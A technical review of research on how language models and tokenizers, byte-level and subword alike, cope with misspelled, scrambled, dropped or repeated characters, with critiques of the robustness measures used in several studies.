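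Altıntaş and colleagues measure robustness by the relative drop in accuracy:

relative drop = (clean accuracy − noisy accuracy) / clean accuracy

A drop of 0.09 means a model lost 9% of its accuracy. The table lists the English results from smallest drop to largest.

| Change to the text | Byte model's drop | Average drop | Byte model's rank among 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted characters | 0.09 | 0.13 | Joint 2nd |
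| Neighbouring keys | 0.19 | 0.18 | 8th |
| Misread scans, such as 0 for O | 0.18 | 0.16 | 10th |
| Missing spaces | 0.18 | 0.17 | Joint 9th |
| Other typos, such as "doctro" | 0.17 | 0.15 | 9th |
| Letters repeated for emphasis | 0.11 | 0.21 | 2nd |
| Capitalized text | 0.06 | 0.14 | 3rd |
| Spaced text | 0.69 | 0.64 | 13th |

The byte model does well on deletion, repetition and capitals, three of the changes in the usual artificial tests, but is average or worse on the other kinds of typing and scanning errors. It does badly on spaced text, which probably means text with a space between letters, as in Antspeak. In Chinese it ranks first or joint first on neighbouring-key typos and missing spaces, and joint second on characters misread in scanning, but in Italian it ranks joint 12th on neighbouring-key typos.

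These ranks could easily change. The English part has 1,180 examples for 42 kinds of change, or about 28 each, so one answer shifts the relative measure by about 0.04. On deletion, one more mistake would move the byte model from joint second to about sixth.

The published drops also give a first indication of whether a deletion test predicts how models handle real misspellings. The rank correlation calculated from them (1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones) is about 0.6 between deletion and the hand-written English misspellings, but about −0.4 between deletion and neighbouring-key errors. With 14 models and so few questions, the −0.4 could easily be chance, but the results give no reason to expect a model that copes well with missing letters to cope well with wrong ones.

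TokenMonster, a subword tokenizer, has the smallest overall average drop, at 0.17. The byte model averages 0.22, the same as three subword models. TokenMonster's vocabulary has only 32,000 entries, all derived from English text. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest it does well because it limits the number of ways to split the same word. For example, many tokenizers have separate entries for "hello" with and without a space before it, while TokenMonster uses one. Consistent tokens may therefore make a model as robust as bytes do, but the tokenizers differ in too many ways to be sure of the cause.

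Larger models were also more robust to noise. With the Llama tokenizer, the average drop on English noise fell from 0.20 at 300 million parameters to 0.15 at a billion and 0.09 at 7 billion. Drops across the 14 tokenizers ranged from 0.10 to 0.19, so making the model larger helped about as much as choosing the best tokenizer. Results also varied with the random starting values used in training. Three models with a billion parameters each, all using the Llama tokenizer, had drops of 0.09, 0.09 and 0.14.

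Altıntaş and colleagues also tested released models that group bytes, though these differ in training as well as in input. On noisy English text, a Byte Latent Transformer with 1 billion parameters had a drop of 0.06, close to the 0.08 of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. The Bolmo models, which were converted from subword models, had drops of 0.23 at 1 billion parameters and 0.11 at 7 billion. The study didn't include those subword models, so it's unclear whether conversion caused the larger drops.

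### What the relative drop hides

Dividing the drop in accuracy by clean accuracy ignores guessing. Suppose a model's accuracy on four-option questions falls from 30% to 27%. The relative drop is 3/30, or 10%. But guessing gives 25%, so the model lost 3 of its 5 points above chance, or 60%. The robustness score used for H-Net would be 40.

The share of above-chance accuracy lost equals the relative drop multiplied by c/(c − 0.25), where c is clean accuracy and 0.25 is chance accuracy. The multiplier is 6 when clean accuracy is 30% and about 1.4 when it is 90%. The TokSuite models average between 76% and 88% on clean questions, so correcting for chance changes their order very little.

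A small drop in accuracy can be especially misleading for weaker models. Among 20 released models, the small model XGLM-564M has the lowest average drop, 0.09, but its clean accuracy averages only 50%. In Farsi its clean accuracy is 25%, the same as guessing, so noise can't be expected to lower it. Gemma 2 9B has a larger drop, 0.13, but it starts from 92% and answers far more of the altered questions correctly.

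An attempt to repair the Gemma 2 version of TokSuite has a similar problem. It used a method that calculates exact byte probabilities from a model that predicts tokens. The average drop shrank from 0.26 to 0.17, but clean accuracy fell from 86% to 65%, so noisy accuracy also fell, from roughly 64% to 54%.

Even when guessing hardly matters, ranking models by relative drop can be misleading. The byte model gets 90% of the clean English questions right and the Llama version gets all of them. If their drops under deletion are measured from these scores, they get about 82% and 83% of the damaged questions right. Yet by relative drop, the byte model ranks joint second and the Llama version 11th.

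### Noise at thirteen levels

TokSuite's hand-written errors have no adjustable rate, so testers can't use them to plot a degradation curve. Tao and colleagues instead used artificial noise at 13 rates from 0 to 50%, removing words at random in one test and replacing characters with random ones in another.

They began with nine embedding models, which turn a sentence into a vector so that software can compare meanings. The models scored pairs of sentences for similarity, and the researchers calculated the rank correlation between these scores and people's ratings. They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

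score at rate ε / clean score = A·exp(−kε) + (1 − A)

Here k is the decay rate, and A is the share of the score that noise can remove, leaving 1 − A however high the noise rate. For the nine embedding models, A is about 1, so the curve falls towards zero.

With k = 1.5 and 30% of the words removed, the formula gives exp(−1.5 × 0.3) = exp(−0.45) = 0.64, so a model should keep 64% of its clean score. The nine models kept 63% to 65%.

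Their decay rates for removed words all lie between 1.41 and 1.57, although the models have four different designs and range from 23 million to 335 million parameters. For replaced characters, the decay rates range from 5.68 to 8.70, and the formula fits less well. With 10% of characters replaced, it predicts that the models keep 42% to 57% of their scores, but they kept 51% to 63%.

Scores decay faster under character noise mostly because the same noise rate damages more words. Replacing 10% of characters damages about 41% of five-letter words, while removing 10% of words affects only 10%. With k = 1.5, removing 41% of the words would leave 54% of the score, which is within the range for character noise at 10%. On average, then, a word with a wrong letter lowered these models' scores about as much as a missing word, or slightly less. The spread between models is more interesting because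 the number of damaged words can't explain it.

### Word noise and character noise in 18 language models

Tao and colleagues next tested 18 language models from nine families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the next token after clean and noisy versions of the same text. They measured the difference with Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS), which is 0 for identical predictions and at most ln 2, about 0.69. They plotted 1 − JS, which starts at 1 and falls as the predictions diverge.

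Dividing the standard deviation across models by the mean at each noise rate, then averaging over the rates, shows how far the curves differ. This variation was 2.0% for removed words and 4.8% for replaced characters. For the embedding models, it was 2.2% and 14.2%.

For language models, the gap between word and character noise depends partly on the scale. Since JS can't exceed 0.69, 1 − JS can't fall below 0.31, which limits how far apart the curves can be. When the researchers divided JS by the level at which each model's curve flattened out, the variation between models was 5.7% for words and 7.0% for characters, so the ratio of character to word variation fell from 2.4 to 1.2. The choice of model accounted for 0.7% of the differences between results under word noise and 4.6% under character noise. The models seem to differ more under character noise, but how much more depends on the measure.

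JS measures how much a model's predictions change, not whether they become wrong. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, JS at 10% character noise was 0.31 with 3 billion parameters and 0.36 with 72 billion. This doesn't mean that the larger model understood less, since more definite predictions may have more room to change.

### Are tokens the cause?

Tao and colleagues attribute the different effects of word and character noise to tokenization. Removing a word leaves the other tokens unchanged, but a wrong letter breaks the word into fragments that vary by tokenizer, so the same typo affects models with different vocabularies differently.

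They measured disruption as the minimum number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the clean sequence into the noisy one. At a 10% noise rate, character noise changed 0.66 to 0.86 tokens per original token, and word removal changed 0.09 to 0.11. Character noise therefore changed 6 to 10 times as many tokens as word removal, and this ratio fell towards 4 at higher noise rates.

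The ratio of 4 to 10 compares character replacement with word removal at equal rates, although the paper also describes it as a ratio per edit. The 40-character owl sentence has eight words, so a 10% rate replaces four characters but removes only 0.8 words on average. Replacing one character changes 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while removing one word changes 1.0 to 1.7. The ratio per edit is therefore about two or three, and much of the higher ratio comes from making more character edits.

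The best evidence that tokenization affects robustness to noise is a comparison with CANINE, a model that reads characters. Tao and colleagues gave it the same further training as three subword models. With 10% of characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its clean score, while the subword models kept 49% to 55%. All four kept 85% to 90% when words were removed, so CANINE wasn't simply better at handling damaged sentences. However, CANINE is only one model, and its original training also differed from that of the subword models.

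Sharing a tokenizer makes models' responses to noise more similar, but not identical. Among embedding models with BERT's tokenizer, the variation under character noise was 8.6% instead of 14.2%. The decay rates of four such models still ranged from 7.2 to 8.7, about half the full range. Two of them, the base versions of BGE and E5, have the same underlying network, yet their rates are 8.70 and 7.41. The difference must come from their training or from how they combine the vectors of individual tokens.

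In another test, the researchers kept the share of damaged characters constant but grouped them into longer runs. Going from single characters to runs of 12 halved the disruption to tokens and reduced the variation between models from 14.3% to 5.6%. This fits their explanation, but longer runs also damage fewer words, so the test doesn't separate the effect of changing fewer tokens from the effect of damaging fewer words.

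### Different tokens for undamaged text

Changing the tokens but not the text isolates the effect of tokenization more cleanly. *Broken Tokens?* does this with single-character tokens. When Zheng and colleagues instead split the text at random into smaller tokens from each model's vocabulary, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. Finer splits generally reduced performance more.

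*On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) similarly reports losses of less than 10% on school arithmetic when models receive every character as a separate token. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) applies both kinds of re-splitting to several languages and finds that robustness differs by language.

Unusual tokens alone therefore reduce a strong model's performance fairly little. The three models Zheng and colleagues tested all have vocabularies built by repeatedly merging frequent pairs, yet one lost four times as much performance as another. Robustness to disrupted tokens evidently depends on what a model has learned as well as on its tokenizer. Tao and colleagues also found that the number of changed tokens isn't enough to predict the harm. When removing a word and replacing a character disrupted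 the token sequence equally, removing the word moved the sentence's vector about three times as far.

### Training on noise

Tao and colleagues trained two copies of BERT as embedding models, one of them with character noise in half its training pairs. Training with noise lowered the decay rate from 8.4 to 6.2 and raised the share of the score kept at 10% noise from 52% to 59%. This clear improvement suggests that the tokenizer does not set a firm limit on robustness, although the result is still well below CANINE's 70%.

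Language models improved more. Further training on text with character noise cut the average JS at 10% character noise from 0.30 to 0.17, the same level that removing 10% of words had caused before the training. Training on text with missing words lowered it just as far, though the researchers tried this on fewer models. Because the tokenizers stayed the same, much of the original weakness came from a lack of training on corrupted text.

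Training on the noisy text increased the variation between models under character noise from 4.9% to about 12%, so some models learned much more from it than others. Sharing a tokenizer and a noise recipe would still be a poor reason to assume that two models are equally robust.

### From replaced characters to dropped and repeated bytes

Unlike replacing a character, dropping one shortens the word and shifts the letters after it, so the decay rates for replacement don't apply to dropping.

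Models seem to differ at least as much when bytes are dropped as when characters are replaced. Tao and colleagues tried several other kinds of noise on the nine embedding models, and the variation between models was 17.7% for dropped bytes and 19.1% for deleted characters, compared with 14.2% for replaced characters. They give no decay rates for these tests, and they didn't try dropping bytes on the 18 language models.

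They didn't test repetition. Under the token explanation, repetition should harm a subword model more than dropping does, because at the usual rates it breaks up more words. This is doubtful, since repetition harmed mT5 less than dropping did in the ByT5 experiments.

TokSuite, by contrast, found larger losses from repetition than from deletion. Its 13 subword models lost an average of 0.22 when letters were repeated for emphasis and 0.14 under deletion, while the byte model lost 0.11 and 0.09. The amount of corruption was chosen by hand and differed between the two operations, so these results don't settle which is worse. As in the Byte Latent Transformer tests, bytes had a larger advantage for repetition than for dropping.

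### What one corruption rate misses

Tao and colleagues also measured accuracy at several rates of character replacement on two ordinary tasks: sorting news articles into four topics and judging whether a film review is positive or negative. The table shows percent accuracy for Qwen2.5 7B after fine-tuning on clean or noisy text.

| Task and training | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
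| News, clean training | 76 | 78 | 76 | 78 | 76 | 61 |
| News, noisy training | 72 | 73 | 73 | 72 | 71 | 66 |
| Reviews, clean training | 91 | 88 | 83 | 77 | 71 | 55 |
| Reviews, noisy training | 91 | 89 | 88 | 79 | 77 | 74 |

When the model is trained on clean text, its accuracy on news doesn't fall up to a noise rate of 20%, then drops 15 points by 30%. A test only at 10% would have made the model look immune to the noise. On reviews, the same model's accuracy declines steadily from the start and ends close to chance, which is 50%. Perhaps a few intact words are enough to identify a news topic, so accuracy holds until too few are left, whereas a review's sentiment may depend on one particular word.

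The curves for news also cross. The model with clean training leads by 3 points at 10% noise and by 5 at 20%, but the model with noisy training leads by 5 at 30%. Which model looks more robust therefore depends on the noise rate the tester chooses. Noisy training also lowered accuracy on clean news articles by 4 points, although Tao and colleagues describe clean accuracy as essentially unchanged.

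A fitted decay rate can hide accuracy that holds steady and then plunges, because the exponential formula always falls fastest at the start and then levels off. Even the curves for removed words depart from it slightly. When the researchers let the shape vary, the best fit was flatter at low rates and steeper later, which means that the first few missing words did less harm than the simple formula predicts. (The researchers interpret this result as disproportionate damage from the first words.) The scores at each rate are therefore safer evidence of graceful degradation than the decay rate k. Where accuracy drops sharply between two tested rates, as it does on news between 20% and 30%, only tests at rates in between can show whether the fall is gradual or abrupt.

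## Large subword models that read garbled text

Tao and colleagues found that further training on noisy text made the language models they tested much less sensitive to wrong letters, without a change of tokenizer. Ordinary training may expose very large models to similar noise, because web text contains so many misspellings. By 2023, one such model could read text far more damaged than any in the byte-dropping tests.

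### GPT-4 and scrambled words

Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, shuffled the letters inside words and left numerals unchanged. The mildest version kept the first and last letters of each word in place. The harshest allowed every letter to move, so "Jon Rahm won the" became "oJn amRh wno het".

In the first task, the model had to restore the original sentence. The researchers counted edits, meaning the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into another:

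recovery rate = 1 − (edits still needed after the repair / edits needed before it)

A fully scrambled sentence was, on average, about 135 edits away from the original. GPT-4's restored versions were 5.5 edits away, a recovery rate of 96%.

In the second task, the model answered multiple-choice questions about a scrambled passage. Cao and colleagues also ran this task with random letters in place of the real ones, to measure how many questions a model could answer without reading the passage. The last column of the table shows how much of its advantage over that baseline each model kept when the passage was scrambled. All figures are percentages, and the models saw no worked examples.

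| | Recovery, first and last letters fixed | Recovery, all letters scrambled | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, all letters scrambled | Accuracy, random letters | Margin kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7 | 95.9 | 97.7 | 93.4 | 62.1 | 88 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90.8 | 77.9 | 97.1 | 81.8 | 52.6 | 66 |
| text-davinci-003 | 82.4 | 18.6 | 93.9 | 77.5 | 54.9 | 58 |
| Llama 2 70B | 71.3 | below 0 | 88.4 | 67.9 | 57.2 | 34 |
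| Falcon 180B | 82.7 | below 0 | 84.7 | 65.0 | 57.2 | 28 |
| ByT5-XXL | below 0 | below 0 | 73.1 | 26.3 | 25.1 | 2 |

Llama 2 keeps 34% of its margin over the measured floor. It would seem to keep 68% if the floor were set at 25%, which the H-Net robustness score assumes for four-option questions.

ByT5-XXL, the only model in the table that reads bytes, did worst. Its recovery rates are weak evidence of how well it reads garbled text, because it wasn't trained to follow instructions. Even when only a fifth of the words were scrambled, its output was further from the original than the scrambled text was. On the question task, which is a fairer test for it, it kept 67% of its margin with a fifth of the words scrambled but almost none with all of them scrambled. Byte input evidently doesn't help much once the bytes are in the wrong order.

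GPT-4's success with scrambled words doesn't show that it would handle dropped letters equally well. Scrambling keeps all of a word's letters, which can be enough to identify it. For example, the letters of "doghouse" spell only one common English word. Dropping letters removes some of that information.

### Dropped and doubled letters in translation

Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, did test dropping and repetition. They altered one character in 10% to 100% of the words of each test text, by deleting it, doubling it, swapping it with its neighbour or replacing it with an adjacent key. They compared four subword systems:

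- OPUS, a family of small models with 74 to 235 million parameters, each trained for one language pair.
- NLLB, a translation model for 202 languages with 3.3 billion parameters.
- Tower, a 7-billion-parameter language model based on Llama 2 and tuned for translation.
- GPT-3.5, whose size and training data are unknown.

They scored translations with COMET, a trained model that compares a translation with the source and a human translation. They then fitted a straight line to the losses at different noise rates. The table gives each system's English-to-French score on clean text and the points that, according to the line, it would lose if every word had an error.

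| | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 87.7 | 88.1 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| One character deleted | −64.3 | −21.6 | −18.6 | −7.3 |
| One character doubled | −47.4 | −3.6 | −2.9 | −1.3 |
| Two characters swapped | −71.0 | −21.8 | −18.7 | −4.5 |
| One wrong key | −73.4 | −25.1 | −27.1 | −8.2 |

The systems scored within about a point of each other on clean text, but their losses from swapped letters differed by more than 66 points. None of the open systems had special training or architecture for robustness. If words average about five letters, deleting one letter per word removes roughly a fifth of the letters, twice the usual 10%, though it leaves the spaces intact. The test included no byte-level system, so it can't show whether one would have done even better.

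This also compares dropping with repetition more cleanly than the usual tests do, because both operations alter the same number of characters. Doubling characters did less harm than deleting them for every system in all eight translation directions. For NLLB translating from English to French, the difference was sixfold.

In Korean, Tower kept more of its tokens intact than NLLB but was no more robust, which is some evidence that token changes alone do not explain the damage. With one keystroke deleted from every word, Tower's token sequences overlapped with the clean ones far more than NLLB's did (62 against 35 on a 100-point scale), because Tower already splits Korean into very small pieces. Yet Tower lost slightly more when translating Korean to English, 24.6 points against 20.8.

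### From fragments to a word

Suppose a tokenizer splits "doghose", a misspelling of "doghouse", into "dog", "h" and "ose". In a transformer, attention can carry information from the first two pieces to the last. The feed-forward step can then turn the combined information into a vector close to the one for "doghouse", and later layers can process the word almost as if it were spelled correctly.

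In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for this process in Llama 2 7B. They took words that had their own vocabulary entries and split them into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts" for "cats". At each layer, they checked whether the vector at the last piece was closer to the whole word's entry than to any other entry. By layer 15, this was true of more than 80% of the words. When they instead swapped, deleted or inserted a character, the model recovered about 40% of the words at the single best layer, and 66% when recovery at any layer counted. A model can therefore repair many misspellings internally, but much less reliably than it joins correctly spelled pieces.

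To test whether the feed-forward steps cause the recovery, the researchers split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the feed-forward updates that matched the whole word. This affected only about 5% of layers, but recovery fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random updates had little effect. They also split country names and asked the model for each country's capital. Accuracy was 88% with nothing removed, 74% after random removals and 41% after targeted ones.

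Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located the start of the process more precisely. In the same model, the split "po" and "or" produces a vector close to that for "poor", but "err" and "or" does not produce one close to that for "error". The researchers copied the attention output at the last piece from successful splits into failed ones with the same ending. At layer 1, the second layer, this moved the result 53% of the way towards the successful word. When the two words instead shared their first piece, as "folder" and "food" do, copying the attention output had almost no effect, but copying the feed-forward output moved the result 53% of the way. Attention apparently supplies the earlier piece, and the feed-forward step combines it with the last one.

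Words split into more pieces take more layers to assemble. Two-piece words were mostly complete by layer 2, and six-piece words by layer 6. Noise that breaks words into many pieces may therefore leave a model fewer layers for the rest of its processing. But the interventions in both studies used correctly spelled words, so they show how a model joins pieces and only suggest how it corrects errors.

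### Interventions on misspelled words

In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) asked models to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan". They inserted a random letter or digit into the most important word of the definition, then looked for neurons (single units in the feed-forward layers) that were more active on the misspelled version than on clean text or on clean text split into as many tokens as the misspelled version.

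Switching off the top 0.5% of these neurons in Gemma 2 2B lowered accuracy on misspelled definitions from 86% to 73%, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that the neurons are important for fixing typos. But accuracy on clean definitions fell too, from 100% to 84%, so the neurons seem to help with understanding words in general. If they specialized in fixing typos, switching them off should have widened the gap between clean and misspelled text, but the gap narrowed from 14 points to 11. It also narrowed in the 9-billion-parameter version and stayed the same in the 27-billion one.

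In the two larger models, switching off the attention heads that responded most to typos did less damage than switching off random heads. Tsuji and colleagues also suggest that models use wide context to fix typos, whereas *Word Form Matters* (2025) found that damaging the surrounding context had little effect on how well models reconstructed scrambled words.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found that the fragments of mistyped words receive disproportionate attention. In one experiment on 100 arithmetic problems, they made Llama 3.1 8B distribute its attention as it would over the clean text, but left the damaged tokens in place. Accuracy fell further. It also fell in the three other models they tested, though the drop for one of them, Mistral, could be due to chance. In Llama, restoring the clean token vectors alone recovered 56% of the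 original loss, and restoring both the vectors and the attention recovered 71%. Restoring both almost recreates the clean input, so the harm from clean attention alone is the more informative result. Perhaps a model has to distribute its attention differently over a broken word to piece it together.

### Newer models under typing errors

Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026 that can write out reasoning before it answers. They altered one letter in 10% of the words. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on four benchmarks: yes-or-no questions, practical common sense, HellaSwag and school arithmetic.

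| | Clean | Wrong key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |

These losses are hard to reconcile with the earlier results. GPT-4 lost 4 points when every word was scrambled, while the newer GPT-5.4 lost 9 points when one word in ten had a wrong letter.

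The treatment of numbers may explain part of the difference. Cao and colleagues kept numerals intact. Zhu and colleagues don't mention doing so, and they report that damaged numbers account for most of the arithmetic failures. If the noise damages numbers as often as words, a problem with three numbers has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of containing a damaged one. But arithmetic is only one of the four benchmarks, so this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

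The size of the losses also varies within the study. In the main test, swapped letters lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on arithmetic from 69.8% to 42.0%. In a separate experiment with the same model, benchmark and noise rate, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.2%. Sampling error can't explain this gap, so the two tests must have differed in some other way.

Scores also fell in other recent tests. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that typos and spacing changes lower the scores of even the largest models it covers by several points, and that Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, lost about as much as open models. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) added typos (deletions, swaps or wrong keys) to every second, third or fourth word of legal questions, and accuracy generally fell in all three models tested.

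There is no known controlled test of dropping or repetition on a flagship model of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) deletes and duplicates characters, but it studies models whose parameters have been rounded to save memory. How well the strongest current models perform on the usual byte-dropping test is therefore unknown.

### Reading damaged text or repairing it first

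A model can reconstruct damaged words inside its layers and answer directly, or it can first write out a corrected version of the text and work from that. Writing out "doghouse", for example, puts the word's normal tokens into the model's context, so later steps no longer depend on the fragments. But writing the correction takes extra computation, and a wrong correction can cause errors in later steps.

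Most of Cao and colleagues' question tests measured whether models could answer directly from garbled text. The prompt ended with "the answer is", and in the published examples GPT-4 immediately named an option, so it reached 93% accuracy without first writing out a corrected version of the text.

On a set of algebra problems, by contrast, the models could write out their reasoning. Given worked examples in clean text, GPT-4 scored 66.9% on clean problems and 64.2% on fully scrambled ones, while GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 52.8% to 29.9%. In one published answer, GPT-4 began by unscrambling the question without being asked. In another, it correctly read the speeds and times in a scrambled train problem without rewriting them, but got the arithmetic wrong. GPT-4.1 nano also sometimes commented on errors, and began several answers to the legal questions with "Likely a typo...", despite an instruction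 to give only the choice.

Correcting garbled text first helps most when a model handles errors poorly. *Robustness of Prompting* (2025) reports that prompts with instructions to correct errors made GPT-3.5 Turbo more robust. Peters and Martins used a fine-tuned mT5-Large to correct spelling before translation. For English to French, this raised OPUS's score by more than 40 points when at least half the words had errors, but slightly lowered GPT-3.5's. On Reddit posts, where only about 2% of English words were misspelled, correction lowered every system's score by at least a point.

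The corrector also repaired deletions less accurately than doublings. It raised the chrF score, which measures character overlap, from 68.2 to 95.0 for English text with a doubled letter in every word, and from 47.0 to 83.2 for text with a deleted letter in every word.

Written reasoning didn't protect GPT-5.4, which lost 14.7 points to wrong keys with high reasoning and 9.3 points without it. Zhu and colleagues also found that spelling correction and self-repair didn't consistently help the models they tried. They attribute this to the link between damaged tokens and misdirected attention, and argue that each remedy fixes only one of the two. This is unconvincing for spelling correction, because a correctly repaired sentence gives the model clean tokens and so fixes both. A simpler explanation is that the corrections were wrong or missing, since a corrector would fail on the same numbers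 that a model can't read directly.

Codebreaking is the extreme case of deliberate repair. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026) describes how Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to solve a Napoleonic cipher from 1809 in six hours. Schneier (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*, quotes an account in which the same model wrote its own Enigma simulator and searched for the key, using a place name as a guess at part of the message. These results show that the model can solve puzzles when it has time and tools, but they are poor evidence of how accurately a model reads a customer's misspelled question in a single pass.

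### Scale, training text or memorized sentences

Larger models tend to read damaged text better, at least within a model family. On fully scrambled passages, Llama 2 kept none of its margin at 7 billion parameters, 12% at 13 billion and 34% at 70 billion. Larger models also stayed more accurate as typos increased in Tsuji and colleagues' test.

But size doesn't reliably predict robustness across model families. Falcon, with 180 billion parameters, kept less of its margin than Llama 2 70B. Peters and Martins compared two multilingual translation models of similar size, NLLB (1.3 billion parameters) and M2M (1.2 billion). NLLB handled swapped letters about as well as its 3.3-billion-parameter version, while M2M did nearly as badly as OPUS. *LANTERN* (2026), which tests typos and repeated characters, also finds no clear correlation between size and robustness, but some of its models scored slightly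 higher with noise than without, so many of the differences may be too small to rank models by.

Training text is the explanation with better experimental support. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on Wikipedia text with some of its words scrambled, and it then restored fully scrambled sentences better than Falcon 180B. Fine-tuning on the same text without scrambling did not help. A third version was trained only on swaps of neighbouring letters, which resemble real typos. When the first and last letters stayed in place, it restored sentences about as well as the version trained on scrambled words. Training on ordinary misspellings can therefore help a model read less familiar kinds of corruption. The gains of Llama 3.1 over the Llama 3 model trained on less text also fit this explanation. Training text doesn't fully explain GPT-4's ability to read scrambled text, because fully scrambled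 prose is rare on the web and OpenAI hasn't disclosed what GPT-4 was trained on. Size may determine how much a model learns from the errors in its training text.

Memorized test sentences can't explain GPT-4's main result, because Cao and colleagues tested the version dated 14 March 2023 on questions from news quizzes published between 17 March and 4 August that year. The training data may well have included Jon Rahm's name, but it could not have included a report of the tournament he won that April.

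Memorization is harder to rule out in the other tests, which use public benchmarks, and it could bias the results in either direction. A model that has memorized a sentence may recognize it despite the damage and look more robust than it is. But if it has memorized only the answer to an exact wording, a few typos may be enough to stop it from producing that answer, and the drop in accuracy would look like a failure to read the garbled text.
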